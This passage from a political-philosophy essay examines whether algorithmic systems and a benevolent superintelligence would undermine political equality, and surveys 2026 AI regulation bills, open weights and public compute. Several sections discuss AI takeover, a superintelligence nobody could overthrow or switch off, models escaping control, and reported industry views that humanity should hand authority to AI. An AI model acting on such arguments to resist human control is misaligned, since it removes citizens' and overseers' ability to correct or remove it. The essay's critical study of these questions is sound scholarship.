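| Those people cannot check it | Depends on courts, voters and rivals | Almost certainly | Usually, because there is nobody to appeal to |
| *Anarchist:* a separate group enforces the rules | Yes, though it may be small | Only if people carry out its decisions | Yes, but scattered |
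| Experts rule | Yes | In part, since the experts don't fully understand it either | In part |
| A few own what everyone needs | Often | Often | Sometimes |

Lazar offers a rough test under which a system itself has power if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules fails the test, so the power belongs to whoever put it in place. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude pass fairly clearly, but he stresses that this does not make them conscious or morally responsible for what they do.

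A chatbot's developer may still effectively control it. When Grok began bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI stopped it quickly. A developer is like the owner of a large newspaper, who didn't write this morning's articles and may not have read them, but can set the paper's line, dismiss the staff or close it down. Most people would say that both the owner and the journalists have power. The same could be true of a developer and its chatbot. Users would then have two powers to worry about, and the developer couldn't excuse itself by pointing to the chatbot's power.

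Sparks and Jayaram would deny that the chatbot is a power, because they hold that automated systems aren't agents. But Pettit's own definition of an agent is broad. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit say that an agent represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts to achieve those goals. Their first example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. If that robot is an agent, so is an AI system that books flights or manages a warehouse.

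Pettit could still say that domination requires more than this, because a dominator must be able to interfere intentionally and must know about its power. The robot on the table has no knowledge of anyone. We can't safely say the same of every current AI system, since some can describe in detail what they can do to a user's files. It is an open question whether they know this in Pettit's sense. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for very advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", a prospect they thought remote. They were writing in 2022, before companies sold systems that pursue a task for hours without supervision.

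Suppose, though, that no AI system is ever fully an agent. Muldoon and Raekstad mention a fictional legislator who builds machines to run an oppressive regime and then dies. He dominated his subjects while he was alive. A republican who thinks domination requires a living dominator would have to say that they became free when he died, even though the machines went on treating them exactly as before. Muldoon and Raekstad count this as algorithmic domination but leave open whether the machines themselves are the dominators.

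The legislator's country is also a difficult case for the idea of political equality. No living citizen there has higher standing or more say than another, so its citizens are political equals, as people are where nobody can vote. But they have lost self-government. Real systems are unlikely to leave people so equal, because somebody owns the building the machines run in and somebody knows how to switch them off. A person who could stop a harmful system and decides not to has a great deal of power over everyone it harms, even if he could not make it do anything else.

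### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, an American in his forties, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. One rejection reached him at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools, some of which use machine learning, discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, without deciding whether the claim was right. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. It denies that its tools discriminate and says that employers make the decisions.

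The case raises a problem that would remain even if the tools were unbiased. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all suitable applicants. If they decide independently, an applicant has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model with the same settings, the chance is 1 in 2. The average applicant gets five rejections either way, but sharing a model shuts half of the applicants out of every job without anyone having decided that they should be.

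If a single vendor's model is responsible for the rejections, republicans can treat the vendor much like a landlord who owns every house in town. It may not have meant to exclude anyone, but it can decide whom everybody rejects. The American court moved in this direction in 2024, when it held that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers. The case is harder when ten vendors train separate models on similar data and the models happen to reject the same people. On Pettit's account, this is more like a recession than like domination by a master, since no agent has the power to bring it about. Lazar similarly prefers to speak of power only where there are agents, although he accepts that social structures can have effects that would count as power if somebody had decided on them.

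Republicans can still object that an applicant whom nine employers have rejected has to take whatever the tenth offers, so the joint effect leaves him open to domination by an ordinary boss. Gädeke goes further. She thinks a system can disempower people without any particular dominator. Sparks and Jayaram concede that if she is right, republicans have no special reason to prefer programs to officials. Her view seems the better guide here, because a group that every employer's software marks down has a lower standing than other citizens, even if each company acted independently.

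### Bureaucracy without bureaucrats

The anarchist argument doesn't depend on identifying a single person responsible, so it might apply to algorithms more easily than the republican one. Dan McQuillan, a critic of AI who draws on the anarchist tradition, thinks it does. In *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI*, he describes AI as an upgrade to bureaucracy. He argues that both sort people into categories so that somebody far away can deal with them in bulk, and that both are presented as neutral because they ignore the details. He thinks a benefit claimant facing such a system stops being a person with rights and becomes a "supplicant to an algorithm".

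His examples include SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to find people who might be cheating on housing or benefits. High water use, for instance, could suggest that somebody who claimed to live alone did not. The authorities used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022) adds NarxCare, an American system that uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. It sometimes counted drugs prescribed for the patient's dog. Many states require doctors to consult such databases, and some people with painful illnesses then could not get medication from their own doctors.

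NarxCare closely fits Bakunin's fear of government by scientists. Even doctors, who are experts themselves, may defer to a score they can't examine, because the state monitors their prescriptions too. Bakunin could ask several engineers about a railway and then ignore them all, but a patient with a bad score may find that every doctor she asks is looking at the same score.

McQuillan overstates his case when he argues that AI's basic operations automate discrimination, whatever its users intend. Classification can also find people who are entitled to help from the state. American schools match their records against those of food aid programmes and give free meals to the children they find, without waiting for the parents to apply. SyRI could have searched for people who were missing out on benefits, or for fraud in rich neighbourhoods, but officials decided not to use it for either. A review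 in the Boston Review (2024) makes a similar criticism of another writer, warning that blaming machine-learning tools themselves may obscure the real dangers to political equality.

The anarchist claim about exclusive ownership holds where a company keeps its model secret or owns the only service that people can realistically use. It is weaker where anyone can download a comparable model, although running one for a whole country still takes many chips. The claim that no reform can work is weaker still. A Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020 because it violated the right to private life, and courts also ended Robodebt. An anarchist may point out that Robodebt's victims waited four years while the government ignored its own tribunal. That is a serious complaint about how slowly the checks worked, but it doesn't show that a state can't have better ones.

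Automation changes the premise about enforcers most. Anarchists feared officials who care mainly about keeping their posts, and a program has no post to lose or relatives to favor. Software might abolish Bakunin's ruling class if it consisted only of clerks and inspectors. But Robodebt still had ministers who wanted the savings and private debt collectors who pursued the money. A lender that can disable a borrower's car remotely doesn't need the debt collectors. The people at the top keep their power, and fewer people below them are in a position to refuse an order.

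## Would citizens be political equals under a benevolent superintelligence?

Robodebt's victims faced ministers who wanted savings and a formula that got their incomes wrong. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, might have neither fault. If it governed wisely and cared about everybody equally, people might be richer, healthier and more fairly treated than under any human government, and it isn't obvious what objection they would still have.

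### The pets of a kind owner

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that computers might one day take control and that, with luck, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people worried about superintelligence have since looked for ways to keep it friendly to humans. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would still be pets under a friendly superintelligence. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only while the owner allows it. This is the republican argument about the kind master, which Sparrow tests against several designs that might seem to escape it.

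Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered with people only for their own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, because the people could not resist if they disagreed about what was good for them.

An AI with a more modest role might ask people what they wanted, listen to their debates and carry out their decisions, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea. But he says a government's power has to be "hostage to reason", which means that the government must justify itself to citizens, who can stop it if they aren't convinced. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that could outwit every attempt to limit its power, so it would listen only for as long as it chose to.

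Engineers might instead build an AI that could never turn against people. Sparrow admits that this possibility tests the limits of republican intuitions. He thinks an AI that will never want to harm people is still their master if it has the power to do so. If its design makes it incapable of wanting to harm them, he accepts that people could remain free, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence. He also fears that an AI with permanently fixed motives might keep acting on an idea of people's interests that they did not share.

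A republican would find it awkward to accept that people could be free under such an AI, because Lovett and Pettit want protection that works whatever the powerful party wants. Here the only protection is what the AI wants, even if that can never change. Sparrow suspects that an AI with such limits would not be a genuine agent. In that case it could not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, but only because it was not an agent, and it would still rule people.

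Sparrow's argument depends most on the claim that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it doesn't apply to an AI that people could reliably switch off, however clever it was. He takes the claim from writers on superintelligence, among whom he calls it "an article of faith", and says he struggles to judge whether superintelligence is likely at all. Republics already face a milder version of the problem, because most armies could overthrow the governments they serve. But soldiers can refuse to join a coup, while a superintelligence that ran the army and the power stations might not need anyone else's agreement.

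### If the argument also counts against God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said he wanted people to be the family pet and "be taken care of all the time". The philosopher Morgan Luck doesn't go that far, but he thinks Sparrow's premises prove too much.

Luck argues that each of Sparrow's reasons for objecting to a friendly AI also applies to God. God could interfere in anybody's choices, nobody could remove him from power, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. God's perfect goodness doesn't exempt him, because Sparrow holds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. His inability to want evil doesn't exempt him either, because few people conclude from it that God isn't an agent. Luck concludes that anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasons should hope that God does not exist, but expects many people to reject one of the premises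 instead.

Some philosophers would accept the conclusion. Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, calls it anti-theism and argues that it is coherent and might be correct. One reason for it is that in a world with God, people are not the moral equals of every other rational being. Luck himself once defended the hope that there is no God, in *Should We Want God Not to Exist?*, written with Ellerby. Many believers cheerfully call themselves God's servants or slaves. So both sides can agree that God would be a master and disagree only about whether that is bad.

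The comparison with God also leaves out a fact that matters for political equality, which is that some people would build the superintelligence, choose its values and own it. Believers don't think anyone did this with God.

Luck finds some support in Pettit's *Republicanism*. After describing the institutions a free state needs, Pettit worried that they might be an unattainable wish-list, and that perhaps only "creatures of an unattainable cast of mind", god-like or machine-like, could sustain such a republic. Luck thinks Pettit's intuition may run counter to Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be only rhetoric. It probably is. Pettit was asking whether ordinary people are too corruptible to run a republic, and a republic of incorruptible citizens who check one another is very different from rule by one incorruptible machine that nobody can check.

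### As free as is good for us

Luck would give up the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI gives humanity wonderful technologies, which make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. If the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, humans go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while subject to something that can stop them but does so only when that is right.

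Luck's example shows that people shouldn't have sole control over a check that protects outsiders from them, because they would switch it off just when it was needed. Constitutional courts that protect minorities are partly justified by the same reasoning. But these courts decide only certain questions, and legislatures can usually remove a judge who abuses the position. The example justifies a power to prevent atrocities, which is much narrower than a power over everything. However, an AI strong enough to defeat all of humanity could also do anything else it chose, so only its own restraint would limit it to preventing atrocities.

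Luck's other example is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of intimacy and good care, but that parents should dominate them as little as possible. Luck accepts that adults differ from children and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Even so, parental power ends when children grow up, and a court can take children away from cruel parents, while a permanent superintelligence would face neither limit.

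Luck is not sure that a friendly AI would be the kind of agent that can dominate anyone, and it is unclear how people could find out. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that his approach is highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government implicitly assume that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, for example, holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. If citizens couldn't follow a superintelligent AI's reasons, it might treat them as equals without their being able to tell.

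People don't always need to understand an authority. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, which they can judge by its record. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can trust a surgeon whose patients mostly recover, because the patient can check those results for themselves. But if the AI also ran the statistics office and explained what the figures meant, citizens might have no independent record to judge it by.

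Rost sets six requirements for any authority of this kind and concludes that a superintelligence would fail four of them. Better institutions might deal with two of those failures by limiting the AI's powers and making the arrangement more robust. Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet for the other two requirements, which are giving reasons that citizens can follow and avoiding domination. The usual checks would also weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to see what the AI is doing.

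This means that people who accepted the bargain would be trusting the AI without being able to check that it was keeping its side. Luck could still be right that some losses of freedom are worth it. Sparrow himself allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, provided they recognise the prospect as a threat.

### Equal subjects and equal citizens

Sparrow and Luck compare humanity as a whole with the AI, but neither asks how the people it ruled would stand in relation to one another. If the AI ruled everyone alike and no one had special influence over it, they would be political equals, like the people ruled by the dead legislator's machines. Billionaires could still buy more goods than other people, but they could not use money or lobbyists to influence the laws.

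This is equality among subjects, the kind Hobbes promised people under a sovereign, and subjects can have it without any control over how they are governed. Citizens of a democracy are also supposed to have that control and share it equally.

Under Kolodny's theory, there is nothing wrong with equality among subjects as long as no person controls the AI, because his case for equal influence doesn't apply when no human being is anyone's superior. Republican theorists disagree, at least if the superintelligence is an agent. They would say that it dominates everyone equally, and that people who are equally dominated are still unfree.

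Kolodny seems to be right about equality taken alone. The subjects have lost self-government, and they could reasonably miss it without believing that anyone had been placed above them. But the republican argument shows that their equality isn't secure. It lasts only as long as the AI keeps treating them equally, just as the kind master's slave keeps his comforts only as long as his master allows. Citizens who control their government can defend their equal standing, but if the AI began to favour some people, its subjects could do nothing about it.

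Whether people would be worse off depends on how they were governed before. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several ways people could lose power to AI. They could lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, which a benevolent AI would presumably protect. They could also fall under illegitimate power, or humanity could lose its influence over how civilisation develops. By Bales's definition, humanity keeps that influence even if a single dictator wields all of it. Citizens of a working democracy would therefore lose much more than the dictator's subjects, who would lose no say if an AI replaced him and would gain equality with him.

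A compromise might let the AI govern while citizens kept the power to overrule it. If it governed well, they might never use this power, and an outsider could then find it hard to tell whether they still had it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the answer depends on who is responsible for the veto going unused. Citizens who don't use their veto because they approve of the AI's decisions are still in control. They are not in control if the AI has prevented them from using it, and probably not if it has talked them out of ever wanting to.

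*The Veto Variable* also points out that a veto people can use at any time and for any reason is itself an unchecked power over the AI. If an AI turned out to be the kind of being that republicans want to protect from domination, they would have to object to human control as well.

### Who chose its values?

Somebody would have to build the superintelligence and decide what it cared about. "Care about everyone equally" isn't a complete instruction. For example, a district of 100 people might have enough money for only one of three projects. The figures are invented and show how much each person would benefit from each project.

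| Project | Each of 60 townspeople | Each of 30 villagers | Each of 10 hill farmers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 1 | 0 | 330 |
| Hospital | 4 | 6 | 1 | 430 |
| Water supply | 3 | 3 | 3 | 300 |

An AI that follows the majority builds the road, because all 60 townspeople prefer it. An AI that maximises total benefit builds the hospital, and one that does the best it can for whoever benefits least builds the water supply. All three treat people as equals in the sense that nobody's name affects the decision. Whoever chose between these rules settled this dispute and every later one of the same kind, including disputes between people who weren't yet born.

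If that person can still change the rule, the subjects only appear to be equal, because one of them rules the others through the AI. Her choice of rule still determines who gets what, so republicans and Kolodny could both object to her, as they could to the company head who never changes her service's answers.

The case of someone who chose the values and then gave up all power to alter them is less clear. In Plutarch's telling, Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, made the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he returned from the oracle at Delphi, then starved himself to death there so that they would never be released from the oath. Kolodny could accept his laws, since a dead man can't be anyone's superior. AI developers are unlikely to do the same. A living founder who had given up control would no longer have power over anyone, and might not be anyone's superior if nobody deferred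 to her. But she would have had far more say than other people in how all are governed, and they could never vote to undo her choice, whereas they can vote to repeal an ordinary law.

Letting everyone choose the values together would solve this for one generation. Their children would grow up under rules their parents had chosen and nobody could change. An equal say seems to last only if citizens can keep revising the AI's values on equal terms, and then the AI is no longer their ruler. Sparrow's question still applies in that case, because a superintelligence might accept their revisions only as long as it wanted to.

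Sparrow is suspicious of the people who would choose a superintelligence's values. He notes that much of the early work on friendly AI received money from technology investors such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. He suspects that researchers neglect domination partly because admitting that "freedom requires political equality" would call their funders' own wealth and influence into question. This is a guess about motives and doesn't show that the research is wrong. But a very rich person may well find it easier to imagine a benevolent ruler if he helped to choose its values.

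### The argument of November 2026

By late 2026 some people in the industry thought superintelligence was close, and their bosses began to argue publicly about who should control it. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who described a common view inside Anthropic. They said some employees believed that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. Once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, these employees think refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

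Mills connected this view with past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their own judgment of what to reward in people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

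Other executives had already spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

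Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He complained that the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern and letting it finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had mixed views on automating such tasks but called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted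 that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Governing differs from finishing a task, but many important decisions do both. A program that matches donated kidneys to patients completes a task, and it also applies a rule about who should live. Deciding how to distribute a country's income is governing on almost any definition, so the economy in Amodei's essay would cross the line he draws between finishing tasks and governing, though he offered that economy only as a possibility.

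Other people in the industry expect a handover without recommending it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" on it because people think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*). Elon Musk still expects people to become "like pet Labradors". In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says that rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome but is much better than everybody dying.

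The executives mostly argued about whether humans or machines should be in charge, which leaves open which humans. Humans would still be in charge if a superintelligence obeyed only Mark Zuckerberg, only Anthropic's seven founders, or only the directors of OpenAI's foundation. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes and Altman's call at the United Nations for international oversight would both require more than control by a few people. Until such rules bind the companies, though, a country's AI could be under "human control" even if almost nobody there had any say over it.

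## Would public oversight or wider distribution of AI protect equality better?

The two main ways to stop a few people from controlling advanced AI are public oversight and wider distribution. Public oversight would leave the most powerful systems with the companies that run them, but give regulators, courts or voters authority over those companies. Wider distribution would put AI into more hands, so that nobody had so much power over everyone else. Three tests help compare them: whether the people affected by a decision can contest it, whether they can leave, and whether they can remove whoever made it.

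### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most capable AI models. None is law, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would also leave stronger state laws in place.

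| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval of each advanced model | Government safety standards |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

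The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models may improve and require people to keep overseeing the work. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models did something unintended to a third party. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

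The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published text, although its sponsor, Lori Trahan, has revised it since July. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed organisation would assess whether a developer's precautions were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

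Political inequality is not on that list. A company could bias its assistant's answers about an election without creating a catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so it would not cover a president's legal use of AI to watch protesters.

The July text may also miss models it should cover. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that.

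### Who checks the regulator?

Supporters of these bills don't want companies to write their own rules. In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and dozens of allies argued that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Republicans in Pettit's sense would agree, but would then ask who controls the regulator.

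Under the July text, an Under Secretary of Commerce would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the definitions creates this position, which the Commerce Secretary would fill. Other under secretaries of commerce need the Senate's consent. The official with the power to block a model would therefore owe the job to a member of the president's cabinet. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic gives reason to doubt that every government would use that power only for safety.

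The testers need checking as well. The July text requires licensed testers to be independent of the AI industry, but for a separate yearly audit, the developer would choose the auditor and could pay for it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that this kind of arrangement makes audits less reliable. It reports an experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI developers will need auditors even without a new law, because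 a White House body called the SI Force has told them to hire some by 31 December.

Companies also try to shape the rules. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is awkward for a republican, because requiring a court's approval would stop a minister from punishing a company he disliked, but would also slow the government down when a model really was dangerous. A compromise might let the regulator act at once but require it to persuade a judge within days.

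Citizens could contest decisions in a few ways. Under the July text, the regulator would have to publish draft rules and accept comments from anyone, though companies can pay people to write comments full-time. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would let people harmed by a model sue its developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a state's attorney general could receive safety reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Most states elect their attorney general, so voters there would have a second official they could complain to and vote out. The penalty would be small for a large developer, since a single violation at $1 million a day would take about 320 years to use up what Anthropic expected to keep from its share sale.

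The greatest weakness of public oversight is that citizens can't switch to another regulator. Even a person who stops using AI is still affected by how others use it. Removing the regulator would usually mean voting out a president, and few people would base that vote on AI alone.

### A limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

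They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A language model gives a probability to each possible next word in a text, and the better it predicts the text, the lower its perplexity. If a model gives the correct word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. For a text of *n* words, the formula is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*), where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Kaplan objects that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

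The proposal doesn't specify what the first limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company didn't. As it stands, the companies would have to trust each other, and people outside them couldn't contest a limit or remove whoever had set it.

A working limit would help with Sparrow's worry about an AI that nobody could overthrow. It would do less for equality among people, because a handful of founders could control an AI just below the limit as easily as one above it. It might still spread power indirectly by giving rivals time to catch up while the leading company stopped to prove its safeguards, unless only the richest companies could afford to prove theirs.

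### Asking the public

Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how it should make that decision. Earlier, in 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but said the company didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

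Anthropic tried one later that year with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative, what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted online on one another's proposals and could add their own, which produced 1,127 proposals and 38,252 votes. Software grouped people who tended to vote alike, and the researchers kept the rules that had support in every group, so a large group couldn't simply outvote a small one.

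About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with those in Anthropic's own rules. The researchers trained one small model on each set. The two models did equally well on language and maths, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. This suggests that ordinary people can write workable rules for an AI system, at least when researchers tidy up the wording.

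The exercise had a small effect on policy. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Participants could not make the company adopt the others, because it decided what to do with their answers.

Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, can have little influence even when a government runs them. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 residents for three weekends to discuss AI in the European Union, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the main contents of the AI Act the previous December. An assembly can have more influence when politicians have to respond to it. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and the government put the question to a referendum, which passed the next year. No assembly on AI has had that kind of influence.

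### What a download gives away

The other remedy is to distribute AI more widely. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and retrain the model. The developer cannot change or withdraw downloaded copies. A user who dislikes how an open-weight model answers political questions can alter it, or choose a version someone else has altered, without asking permission.

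This solves much of the problem of leaving, at least for people who already have a good enough model. But, like the Pentagon with Claude, they still need a developer to train the next version, and theirs must also be willing to give it away.

Even running a large model takes more memory than a laptop has. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 13 of them. A university or a city can afford that, but most households can't, so in practice most people would use somebody else's copy.

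Training takes far more computing power. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, a model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 H100s for three months. Some leading models need less, according to Kaplan's figures, but he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which involves many experiments before the final run.

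The American government can slow down a company such as Moonshot, which gives its models to everybody. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

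The rule may have good security reasons, but a Brazilian company that has built its business on Moonshot's models now depends on a licensing office in Washington, and it can't contest the office's decisions or vote out the government behind them. Open weights have spread the use of AI much more widely than control over its development.

### More companies

If training remains expensive, more competing developers could at least give people a choice. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. This view suits OpenAI's interests as one of five leading developers, but it is also partly right. A company whose answers favor one political party may lose customers who support the other.

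But competition helps people only as customers. Switching assistants doesn't protect a citizen from the old one's influence on other people's votes, and users can't dismiss the head of an AI company. Antitrust law could stop developers from merging or buying stakes in one another, but courts can't easily break up the few factories that make the best chips.

### Attackers can download them too

Open weights also help people who want to harm others. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and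 thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

So the harm is real but so far tolerable for organisations that can afford good security, which small hospitals and town councils often can't. The illegal reselling also shows that criminals can get access to a model even when its weights are secret, but the company can then close their accounts, whereas it can't recall a model they have downloaded. This difference will matter more as models improve, because nobody could recall a future open model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

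*Introducing AI Futures* rejects both a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions of people and one in which people lack control over the tools they use. Either world would threaten equality. In the first, people would be at the mercy of anonymous attackers even if they could attack in return, so republicans would want the law to protect them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act goes some way towards this by treating the publication of a model's weights as a change that may call for a new risk assessment. But an American law can do little about weights published abroad.

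### Public computers and people's councils

Governments could also own some of the computing power. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights and documentation of its training. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so this version took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Apertus was much less capable than the leading models, but voters can influence the public bodies that paid for it, and researchers don't need a company's permission to examine it.

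Public ownership makes it easier than competition does for people to remove whoever is in charge. It also gives people an alternative to private companies, provided that the public service doesn't replace them all. But officials who allocate scarce computers can favour research and organisations that suit the government, which is the same danger Bakunin saw in a central state bank. Independent allocation boards would help, but whoever appoints their members could still influence their decisions.

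McQuillan would rather not rely on the state. In *Resisting AI* (2022), he proposes that workers and residents form people's councils to decide what technology they need and whether to use AI at all. He also wants to build on mutual aid, in which people organise help for one another directly, as neighbours did with food and medicine during the pandemic. One of his models is the Lucas Plan of 1976. Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer planning to cut jobs, proposed around 150 useful products for it to make instead, including heat pumps and kidney machines. Management rejected the plan.

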